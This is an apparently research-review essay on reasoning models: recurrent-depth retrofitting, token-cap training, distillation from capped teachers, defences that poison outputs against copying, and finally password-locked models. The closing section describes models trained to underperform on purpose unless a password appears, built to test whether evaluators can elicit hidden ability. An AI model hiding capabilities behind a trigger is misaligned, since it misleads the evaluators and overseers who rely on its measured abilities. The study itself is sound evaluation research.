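*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) examined that last question on a very small scale. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has 24 layers, and the middle 12 form the repeating block. If the block runs only once and the model gets no further training, the converted network computes exactly what the original did.

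The training task is to follow a chain of names. The model gets rules such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve", and must name the person a certain number of steps after Ben. Training first graded the model's internal state after every loop, so one loop had to produce Max and two loops Eve. A final phase graded only the answers, and in problems of up to four steps 97.7% of the intermediate states were still correct. When the model ran more loops than a problem needed, it usually continued to the next name in the chain. It therefore seems to have learned a reusable operation instead of memorizing answers.

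Shapiro compared two training budgets. The larger changed 180.6 million parameters, including the whole repeating block. The smaller froze the original weights and trained an adapter, a set of small additions to the network totaling 6.0 million parameters. Shapiro compared the results with three ordinary models trained on the same task, two to answer directly and one to write out its steps.

| Model | All depths (1 to 14 steps) | 11 to 14 steps |
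|---|---|---|
| Looped 0.5B, 180.6 million parameters trained | 84.0% | 53.1% |
| Looped 0.5B, 6.0 million parameters trained | 83.8% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary 0.5B, direct answer | 27.7% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary 1.5B, direct answer | 36.6% | 11.3% |
| Ordinary 0.5B, written steps | 72.1% | 2.5% |

The two looped models were trained on chains of up to eight steps. Training about 3% as many parameters in one as in the other was enough to install the operation. The model with fewer trained parameters was slightly better through 11 steps, and the other was better on the longest chains, from 12 to 14 steps. Both far outperformed a direct-answer model three times their size, which suggests that depth mattered more here than parameter count.

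The comparison with written steps is less convincing. The model that wrote out its steps solved 127 of 128 problems with ten steps, 13 with eleven, and none with more. Shapiro suggests that the text became too long for such a small model to keep coherent. But the test also capped output length, and the model typically wrote 96 tokens whatever the depth, so the longer chains may have been cut off. The models' training histories also differed. The looped model with the larger budget was clearly faster, taking 0.3 seconds on a 14-step problem compared with 2.3 seconds for written steps.

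Across four training set-ups, adding loops let the model work reliably only up to about 1.5 times the number of steps it had trained on. After training on up to 12 steps, it solved 70% of problems with 18 steps, 46% with 20 and 11% with 22. The experimenter also had to set the number of loops, because a component trained to choose it was right on only 70 of 768 problems.

With one loop, the model kept its general skills, scoring within three points of the original model on two sets of school science questions. But extra loops hurt performance on unrelated questions. On one of those sets, an earlier version answered 155 questions correctly with one loop and 71 with eight.

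Adding a second skill caused more damage. When Shapiro trained the model only to follow the chain backward, it solved 63 of 64 problems. When training mixed in the original task, the model with the larger budget solved all 64 backward problems and kept most of its forward skill, but its accuracy on forward problems written in ordinary sentences fell by almost six points. With the adapter, accuracy at the worst-affected forward depth fell to 9% within 100 training steps, and the model solved only two of the 64 backward problems.

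Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so a failed attempt wastes only the training. Shapiro proposes using a separate adapter for each skill over the same frozen weights, but nobody has tested this idea on this model yet.

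## Models trained under a fixed token cap

Developers who train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning usually set a token cap, the largest number of tokens the model may write for one answer during training. The cap saves money, because the compute needed for an answer can grow with the square of its length. Although the cap is a setting in the training program, it can leave a lasting limit in the weights, as happened with the Qwen model in the first section. Small models trained this way are the closest researchers have come to a language model built for one particular compute budget.

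### How the cap affects the reward

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). With a cap of *B* tokens, one round works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight, and the program stops any answer that reaches *B* tokens.
2. A checker looks for a final answer. It gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing.
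3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

The comparison in the third step gives answer *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right, one is wrong, and five reach the cap before finishing. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. An answer cut off two lines before the correct result gets the same penalty as the wrong one, because it contains no final answer for the checker to grade.

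The model can therefore earn more reward in two ways. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) separates them by writing the expected reward on a problem as

$$\text{chance of finishing} \times \text{accuracy of finished answers}$$

If a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, its average reward is 0.42. If it writes less, finishes 90% and gets only 60% of those right, the average rises to 0.54. Skywork's developers saw a similar effect when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model under a cap of 8,000 tokens. At first, the cap cut off about 40% of its answers. Over the next 100 training steps, the reward rose mainly because more answers finished, while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. Some of that fall may have come from the model finishing more answers to harder problems.

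### Better at the cap, worse beyond it

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested how training under a fixed token cap affects a model's use of larger budgets. They trained three small open models, Qwen3.5-4B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on competition mathematics. They trained each model under two caps, with three random seeds per cap, for 18 runs in all. The caps were well below the number of tokens the models normally used. For example, the original Qwen model failed to finish 95% of its AIME answers within 8,000 tokens.

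The test had 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with three answers to each. These are the percentages that Qwen answered correctly with different token allowances, averaged over the three runs for the trained versions:

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1 | 7.8 | 38.9 | 65.6 | 78.3 |
| Trained with a 4,000-token cap | 35.9 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
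| Trained with an 8,000-token cap | 24.3 | 50.2 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |

The model trained under a 4,000-token cap was 34.8 percentage points better than the original at 4,000 tokens but 30.2 points worse at 64,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this loss of benefit from extra tokens budget internalization. Comparing the two models only at the training cap would give the wrong ranking for large budgets.

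All 18 runs showed the same reversal. The next table gives the change in accuracy relative to each original model and the average length of AIME answers at the largest allowance (64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others).

| Model | Training cap | Change at the cap | Change at the largest allowance | Original length | Length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 | 27,320 | 4,970 |
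| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27,320 | 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6,850 | 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6,850 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6,110 | 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6,110 | 1,970 |

A model trained under a token cap can still exceed it. When the Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token cap was allowed more tokens, about a fifth of its AIME answers ran past 4,000. Training had shortened its answers on average, including those that would have benefited from more reasoning.

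The losses were smaller outside mathematics. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token cap scored about 9 points below the original on both GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The version trained with an 8,000-token cap scored 2.2 points below the original on science and 1.0 below on programming, though its average programming answer shrank from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000. Both Nemotron versions did slightly better than the original on science at the largest token allowance. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that these questions often need less extended reasoning, so the original models use many tokens on them without much benefit. Each model was trained only once at each cap, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

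Part of the gain at the cap came from finishing with an answer. Budget forcing, which made the original Qwen model stop after about 4,000 tokens and give an answer, raised its science score from 4% to 60%, close to the 67% of the model trained at that cap. On the AIME, it raised the original model's score only from 0.6% to 9.4%, compared with 36% for the trained model. Training had therefore also taught the model to solve more competition problems in fewer tokens.

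### Why forcing more reasoning did not help

If the capped model had only learned to stop early, preventing it from stopping should restore its old performance. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried this on the Qwen model trained at 4,000 tokens by adding "Wait" up to four times per answer. With a 64,000-token allowance, science accuracy rose by 2.7 points and programming accuracy by 5.0, but AIME accuracy did not change.

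In one example, the model had already found the right answer to a logarithm problem when it wrote "Wait", checked the same multiplication again, and then noted that it had already done so twice. Such repetition can catch a slip, but it doesn't help a model that started with the wrong approach. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training compressed the reasoning itself. That fits the way the reward works, since long explorations were never rewarded during training, and so the habit of trying a second approach when the first one failed was not reinforced.

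However, the test was fairly weak because the extra text averaged only about 2,600 tokens on AIME problems. The total stayed below 8,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original model. The result shows that one simple wrapper failed to restore the model's performance, but not whether a wrapper that produced much longer or more varied reasoning could.

The prompt had a larger effect in another experiment. The researchers trained a version of Qwen with a prompt that always stated a 4,000-token reasoning budget. When they tested it with 64,000 tokens available, leaving out that statement raised its average output from 2,500 to 5,600 tokens and its AIME accuracy from 38% to 52%. A user could therefore undo part of the limit by changing the prompt, but not all of it, since the original model scored 76% in the same experiment.

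### What produces the limit

To look for the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues retrained the original Qwen model several times under an 8,000-token cap, changing one part of the training each time. They also trained two versions on worked examples instead of by reinforcement learning. These are the AIME scores at the cap and with much more room:

| Training | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
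| None (original model) | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Cut-off answers ignored | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Cut-off answers completed, then graded | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Weak anchoring to the original model | 47.1 | 56.2 |
| Strong anchoring to the original model | 32.4 | 70.1 |
| Easier problems | 20.7 | 72.0 |
| Worked examples, naturally short | 7.8 | 83.0 |
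| Worked examples, artificially shortened | 18.5 | 40.4 |

**Treatment of cut-off answers.** Leaving cut-off answers out of the weight update removed the penalty for reaching the cap, but the limit remained, probably because only answers short enough to finish could earn a reward, so training still favoured them. Adding a penalty that grew over the last 512 tokens before the cap made the loss at 64,000 tokens worse. In a third variant, the program closed the unfinished reasoning, gave the model up to 120 more tokens to state an answer, and graded that answer. Long reasoning could then earn a reward, and the limit almost vanished, but the trained model scored no better at 8,000 tokens than the original.

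According to the model card *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, ignoring cut-off answers did let a programming model trained with a 32,000-token cap work well at 64,000 tokens. A 32,000-token cap probably cuts off far fewer answers than a lower one, which may explain the difference.

Anchoring, which penalizes a model for moving away from the original, made little difference when the penalty was weak. A penalty ten times stronger preserved most of the accuracy at 64,000 tokens but lost nearly half the gain at 8,000.

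An 8,000-token cap cut off 79% of the original model's answers to the standard training problems, but only 24% of its answers to GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school word problems. Training on GSM8K raised the score at the cap by less than training on the standard problems did, and lowered the score at 64,000 tokens by only 6.8 points. Training on a harder set, where the cap cut off 99% of answers, lowered the 64,000-token score by about as much as training on the standard set.

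**Naturally and artificially short reasoning.** The worked examples were the model's own correct solutions, with no more than about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. In one set, the model had finished reasoning within that length unaided. For the other, the researchers cut longer reasoning off at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and kept the solutions that were correct. Training on the first set did not lower the score at 64,000 tokens, but training on the second lowered it by 38 points, a larger drop than with standard GRPO. Examples that end mid-reasoning are therefore enough to create the limit without reinforcement learning, and short examples alone don't seem to cause it.

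Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested whether GRPO's averaging over the length of each answer, which favours short correct answers, caused the limit. Removing that average hardly changed the results. The lengths of the answers that training reinforced mattered more than the details of the algorithm, and no variant achieved the full gain at the cap while keeping the original model's performance at 64,000 tokens. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and many of the scores have margins of error of roughly ten points, so the large differences are much more reliable than the small ones.

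### Training again with a larger cap

Someone with access to the weights could raise the token cap and continue training. Luo, Tan and colleagues did this in 2025 with DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, then 24,000, to avoid using compute on long answers from the start.

| Stage | Cap | AIME 2024 score at the start | Score at the end |
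|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 1,040 | 8,000 | 22.9 | 33 |
| Steps 1,040 to 1,520 | 16,000 | 33 | 38 |
| From step 1,520 | 24,000 | 38 | 43 |

A copy of the model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, also gives 43% as the end of the second stage. This is probably a mistake, since the copy gives 38% as the start of the third stage, and the card for DeepCoder, by the same team, lists 33, 38 and 43. The whole process took 3,800 hours on A100 graphics processors and cost about $4,500. Luo and colleagues estimated that training with a cap of at least 32,000 tokens throughout would have taken at least 70,000 hours.

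The first cap clearly did not determine the model's final performance. But these scores don't separate the effect of a higher cap from the effect of more training, or show whether a model that never had the 8,000-token cap would have ended up better. Skywork's developers ran a more direct comparison with two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model. One copy had a 16,000-token cap from the start, while the other had an 8,000-token cap for 540 steps and then a 16,000-token cap. After the increase, the second copy's answers immediately grew longer and more accurate, and within about 500 steps it had caught up with the first, at around 60% on the AIME.

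In a related Skywork run, the model seems to have lost little or no accuracy. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, training with an 8,000-token cap cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, yet accuracy with a 32,000-token allowance stayed about the same as before training. This may differ from Zavidnyi and colleagues' finding because Skywork's cap cut off only about 40% of answers at first, roughly half the share in their standard set-up, which would fit their results on easier data. Training may also have improved the model's mathematics enough to hide a loss from shorter reasoning.

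*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a temporary loss of accuracy from a training stage capped at 8,000 tokens. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 48.4% to 44.6%, and the answers became shorter. When the cap rose to 16,000 tokens, the model improved faster than a copy that had skipped the 8,000-token stage.

Raising a token cap does not always restore the accuracy a model lost under a lower one. The technical report *GLM-4.5* (2025) compares training at 64,000 tokens throughout with training that raised the cap to 64,000 in stages. The model had already learned from worked examples to write answers of up to 64,000 tokens. The stages with lower caps made it "unlearn" this, and its accuracy dropped. The final stage at 64,000 did not fully reverse the drop, and the model ended up less accurate than the one trained at 64,000 throughout. The report calls the drop irreversible, although a longer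 final stage or new examples of long reasoning might still have reversed it.

These results suggest that recovery is easier when the earlier cap was not far below the model's usual answer length. Skywork's model averaged about 12,500 tokens before an 8,000-token cap, while the original Qwen model averaged 27,000 before a 4,000-token cap. Zavidnyi and colleagues did not continue training any of their capped models under a larger cap, so nobody knows how much of the 30-point loss that would recover. Other researchers could test this, because the trained models are published.

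Training can also teach a model to reason past its usual limit by working in short chunks. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program clears the context and restarts the model with the problem, the first hundred tokens of its reasoning and the last 4,000. Each later chunk therefore adds about 4,000 new tokens, and five chunks make up a budget of 24,000. With larger budgets at test time, this model kept improving, while one trained in the ordinary way with a 24,000-token cap levelled off. After a few more training steps with a budget of 96,000, the chunked model solved 49% of the 2024 AIME problems, using 36,000 tokens on average.

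### Larger models, other wrappers and deliberate caps

The models that Zavidnyi and colleagues tested have only four to five billion active parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown. Developers of larger models treat it as a risk. Moonshot AI, for example, alternated between phases with a limited token budget and phases with a larger one when training Kimi K2.5, to keep the model from adapting too closely to short answers. This reduced output by 25 to 30% with no reported loss of performance.

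Most of the wrappers described earlier remain untested on capped models. Besides adding "Wait", Zavidnyi and colleagues measured pass@3 and found that larger token allowances still helped only to a limited extent. Three samples are a small test, and the team did not try recombining answers, searching over steps or giving each call a small piece of the problem. Chunked reasoning is an obvious method to test next. Aghajohari and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models could often continue across chunks without special training, and that models of up to 14 billion parameters kept most of their usual performance. However, a model that has learned to finish within 4,000 tokens might finish in the first chunk.

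The developers in these experiments chose their caps to save computation. An experiment on a cap meant for safety would have to measure a dangerous ability at several token budgets, then give a skilled team time to restore it with wrappers and further training. Training under a low cap could also make a model better at a dangerous task that needs only a short answer, since the same training that reduced accuracy at 64,000 tokens in the existing experiments greatly increased it at 4,000.

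A learned cap does not restrict the original model. Anyone can still download the original Qwen3.5-4B and get 78% on the AIME with 64,000 tokens, without having to remove the cap from the capped version. The cap could restrict outsiders only if the developer kept the original weights private and no comparable model were available.

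## Distilling a stronger model from a limited one

People who can query a capped model but can't download it have no way to train it further. They can, however, train a model of their own on its answers. The usual method is sequence-level distillation:

1. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a set.
2. If the correct answers are known, the user discards the attempts that got them wrong.
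3. The student learns to predict each next token in the remaining text.

For a set *D* of questions *x* and teacher answers *y*, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \sum_t \log p_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *p<sub>s</sub>* is the student's probability for a token given the text before it. A student could learn more from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token. But companies often keep these private, and different model families divide text into tokens differently, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) explains.

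A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would be right exactly as often as the teacher. To do better, the student needs examples better than the teacher's usual output, a way to cancel out the teacher's mistakes, or further training of its own.

### Learning from the teacher's best answers

A user with a reliable way to check answers can sample many from a limited teacher and train the student only on those that pass. Expert iteration similarly trains a network to play board games using moves found by search.

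*Neural Thickets* (2026) used this approach to compress a multi-model procedure into one model. The procedure selects the best of 5,000 variants of a model and combines their answers, so each question needs many runs. On GSM8K, the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.8% and the combined variants scored 76.4%. A single student model trained on reasoning from the top 50 variants scored 74.9%, keeping most of the gain without the extra runs. The distillation took about 2% as much compute as finding the variants.

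A user who doesn't have known answers to train on can use voting instead. In *TTRL* (2025), a model writes many answers to each problem, and reinforcement learning rewards those that match the most common one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. Once a wrong answer becomes the most common, training reinforces it.

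A weak teacher can even be the better choice because it takes less compute to run. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) found that, for the same sampling compute, a small model can solve more of the training problems and produce more varied solutions than a large one. Models trained on the small model's solutions consistently did better.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained students on the reasoning of smaller, less accurate teachers. The teachers had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and their answers could be at most 4,096 tokens long. One student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 60.2% on MATH500 before training. Its scores after training were:

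| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student trained on all answers | Student trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |

The student beat its teacher in all four cases, though training on all of the weaker teacher's answers left it worse than before. Much of the ability probably came from the student, since reinforcement learning without a teacher raised its score to 80.2%. The teacher's reasoning seems mainly to have helped the larger student use what it had already learned.

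Distilling a stronger model from a limited one doesn't work for every pair of models. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that a four-billion-parameter reasoning model could be an ineffective teacher for a 14-billion-parameter student. Very large teachers often did worse than a 32-billion-parameter one.

A teacher model doesn't need to find solutions that are already known. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave a teacher both the question and the solution, and rewarded explanations that helped a student model understand the solution. A seven-billion-parameter teacher trained this way produced better students than existing methods that use reasoning from far larger models.

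### Averaging out mistakes

A student can also surpass a group of teachers who make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from the move lists of games by players rated below a certain level, without being given the rules.

If *k* players are equally represented in the data, a perfect imitator learns the average of their move probabilities:

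$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x*. A model that samples from this average gets the players' average result, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, can let it beat the best player. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its learned probabilities, but near 0 it almost always chooses the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

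Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly among six different mistakes. A model trained to imitate these players chooses the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at a temperature near 0. But if 45% of players make the same mistake, the model almost always makes that mistake at a temperature near 0.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes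 random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one.

*Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform the Experts That Train Them* (2024) stresses that averaging removes errors and provides no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not find. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a student can also combine the knowledge of teachers with different specialities, but its framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Averaging therefore suits a teacher that makes random mistakes better than one that stops reasoning too early. A teacher that stops too early may fail the same hard problems every time, leaving no correct majority for the student to learn.

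### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

After distillation, a student model can train further without its teacher through reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained copies of eight base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by distillation and by reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics questions for both. For the five models with at most three billion parameters, they also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning.

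The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, except for the smallest student, which had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. It wrote one answer per question, and the student trained on the whole set once. These are average scores on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500:

| Model | Base | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
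| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than distillation did in seven of the eight models. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write Python code and make up the code's output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency because answers written this way were often correct, while distillation removed it because the teacher's answers contained no code.

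The combination had the highest average accuracy for all five models. Its advantage over reinforcement learning alone was more than six points for Llama and Gemma, but only 0.5 to 1.3 points for Qwen, which may be noise. The models trained with the combination also had more training in total, so the teacher may not account for the whole advantage.

Javaheri and colleagues also sampled 256 answers per problem from versions of three of the models. When *k* was high, distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did, so the distilled models could solve more problems if given many attempts. This helps explain why distillation followed by reinforcement learning works, since reinforcement learning needs correct answers to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has less than a 0.1% chance of including a correct one. If distillation raises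 the success rate to one in 50, the chance is about 15%.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports this explanation. When data were scarce or rewards unreliable, its Llama models learned substantially from reinforcement learning only if they had first been trained on written reasoning rather than on final answers alone.

Distillation and reinforcement learning can also run at the same time. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the student write its own answers and used the teacher's probabilities to decide which tokens in the successful answers to reinforce most. A Qwen3-4B student's average score rose from 46.3% to 59.0%, about three points higher than when the student only imitated the teacher's probabilities on its own answers.

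### Spreading probability and concentrating it

The two kinds of training also penalize different failures. On average, distillation pushes the student to reduce its distance from the teacher, measured as

$$D(p_t \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_y p_t(y) \log \frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>*(*y*) and *p<sub>s</sub>*(*y*) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to answer *y*. The distance becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. The student therefore learns to spread its probability over everything the teacher does, including the mistakes.

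Reinforcement learning does not penalize the student for leaving out correct answers. Javaheri and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that, with a bonus for varied answers, it minimizes the reverse distance, *D*(*p<sub>s</sub>* ‖ *p*\*), where *p*\* is an imaginary teacher that strongly favours correct answers and treats them all equally. This distance weights each answer by the student's own probability of giving it, so a correct answer that the student never gives adds nothing. The student can therefore do well by concentrating on a few correct answers.

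For example, a teacher might solve a problem with algebra 60% of the time, solve it with geometry 30% of the time, and get it wrong the other 10%. Reinforcement learning gives full reward to a student that always uses algebra, while distillation pushes the student to use geometry too. If a later problem can only be solved with geometry, the distilled student is more likely to solve it within a hundred attempts, though it is more likely to be wrong on any single attempt. Javaheri and colleagues call this account of the pass@k results speculative.

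### Making outputs poor teaching material

Companies have reported large-scale attempts to copy their models, and researchers have looked for ways to make a model's answers less useful for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), the provider slightly changes which tokens the teacher writes, using a small "proxy" model to stand in for the unknown student:

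1. The provider calculates once which change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on held-out reasoning examples.
2. It makes two copies of the proxy, one shifted slightly in that direction and one in the opposite direction.
3. Before the teacher writes each token, the provider compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible token. The difference estimates how much training on that token would harm the proxy.
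4. The teacher then favours the more harmful tokens among those it already considers likely.

The chance of choosing a token is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_t}{\tau} + \lambda \hat{\Delta}\right)$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the teacher's probability for the token, *τ* is the temperature, Δ̂ is the estimated harm and *λ* sets the strength of the poisoning. In one GSM8K test, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% cut the student's from 65% to 56%. Running the two proxy copies roughly doubled the computation for each answer, though a smaller proxy would reduce this cost.

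Trace rewriting changes the reasoning after the teacher has written it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second language model rewrite each answer so that it kept its meaning and conclusion but was less useful for training a student. They optimized the rewriting instruction by testing its effect on proxy students. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-1.5B student fell from 74.9% to 13.6%. The teacher's accuracy rose by 2.9 points because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, corrected some of its errors. A company protecting its strongest model might not see the same improvement, because gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the seven-billion-parameter teacher used here.

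Both defences were tested on students that had no further training. Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test of antidistillation sampling with reinforcement learning afterwards, using a Qwen2.5-0.5B student:

| Poisoning | Relative loss in teacher's accuracy | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Low | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 |
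| Mild | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| High | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 |

Low and mild poisoning lost their effect after reinforcement learning. High poisoning still limited the student's performance, but it severely degraded the teacher's. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss in performance would probably be too much for a commercial model.

The test was weak, however, because the same student reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning with no teacher. The unpoisoned answers had therefore added only 0.3 points for the poisoning to remove. The evidence is somewhat better on Minerva Math, where the unpoisoned answers had added 2.5 points and the students with low and mild poisoning kept nearly all of that gain.

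The result was different with Llama-3.2-3B. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 27.9% with unpoisoned answers, 22.3% with low poisoning and 21.4% with mild poisoning. Both poisoned students did worse than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone (24.3%). Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the poisoned teacher may have been a worse teacher. Either way, the defence worked on this model, but it reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same large amount.

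Trace rewriting might last longer because it barely reduces the teacher's accuracy, but Ma and colleagues tested it only against supervised distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of various defences on three benchmarks, but only one of the 27 combinations, removing the chain of thought on MATH-500, gave substantial protection. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) found that student models that adapt to a defence recover much more ability than standard tests suggest. Students can also still learn from summaries of a model's reasoning.

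### When the teacher has a compute limit

Javaheri and colleagues' results mostly concern weaker students catching up with a stronger teacher. Their smallest student reached 41.6%, far below its teacher's 64.6%. When they distilled a seven-billion-parameter model from a teacher of the same size, the student scored 80.4% and the teacher 82.2%. Their experiments show that a teacher's answers can give reinforcement learning a better starting point, but not that the student will overtake the teacher.

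Yuan and colleagues' student models outperformed their teachers, but those teachers were limited mainly by their size. None of these experiments tested a teacher that had learned to stop reasoning early, as Zavidnyi and colleagues' capped models had.

A student trained on a capped model's answers might inherit the limit. Artificially shortened reasoning created such a limit in the original Qwen model, but naturally short reasoning did not. A capped model's answers could resemble either, since the model finishes them unaided but has learned to compress its reasoning. Reinforcement learning with a larger token cap might then lengthen the student's reasoning, as it did for DeepScaleR.

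A direct test would use one of the published capped models as the teacher, train the student further by reinforcement learning with a larger cap, and compare it with a copy that had the same reinforcement learning but no teacher. This comparison is needed because a student with enough capacity to surpass a limited teacher may not need one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the 7B student did about as well with reinforcement learning alone, and the teacher's main advantage was a much lower training cost.

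## Models whose missing ability is known in advance

When further training improves a model, researchers usually can't tell how much ability remains hidden. They can get around this by hiding one ability themselves, or leaving it out from the start. They then compare the model's score after further training with the score of a model that has the ability intact, which serves as the ceiling.

### Locking a skill behind a password

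In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They made most of the locks as follows:

1. Train a model with seven billion parameters to do a task well, and collect its answers.
2. Train a much smaller model to imitate those answers, which it does badly, and collect its poor attempts.
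3. Train another copy of the larger model on both sets. It learns to give the good answers when the password is present and the poor ones when the password is missing or wrong.

The password was an ordinary sentence telling the model that the problem was special. The researchers took the model's score with the password as the ceiling and tried to reach it without the password.

For programming and mathematics, training on a single correct solution written by GPT-4 often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below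 the ceiling, however many answers the training included.

Training also restored abilities that the examples didn't cover. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and when a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, examples of one helped restore the other. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password, though results on multiple-choice questions varied by subject. An evaluator with good examples of only part of a task might therefore still uncover the model's ability on the rest.

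Reinforcement learning was less reliable because it had to start from the locked model's poor answers. In each round of one method, the model attempted 640 problems and trained on its best 64 answers, so a model that was rarely right trained mostly on mistakes. The method recovered most of the programming skill but did much worse on mathematics, where the small model's imitations were rarely correct. Starting with a few examples of middling quality often helped.

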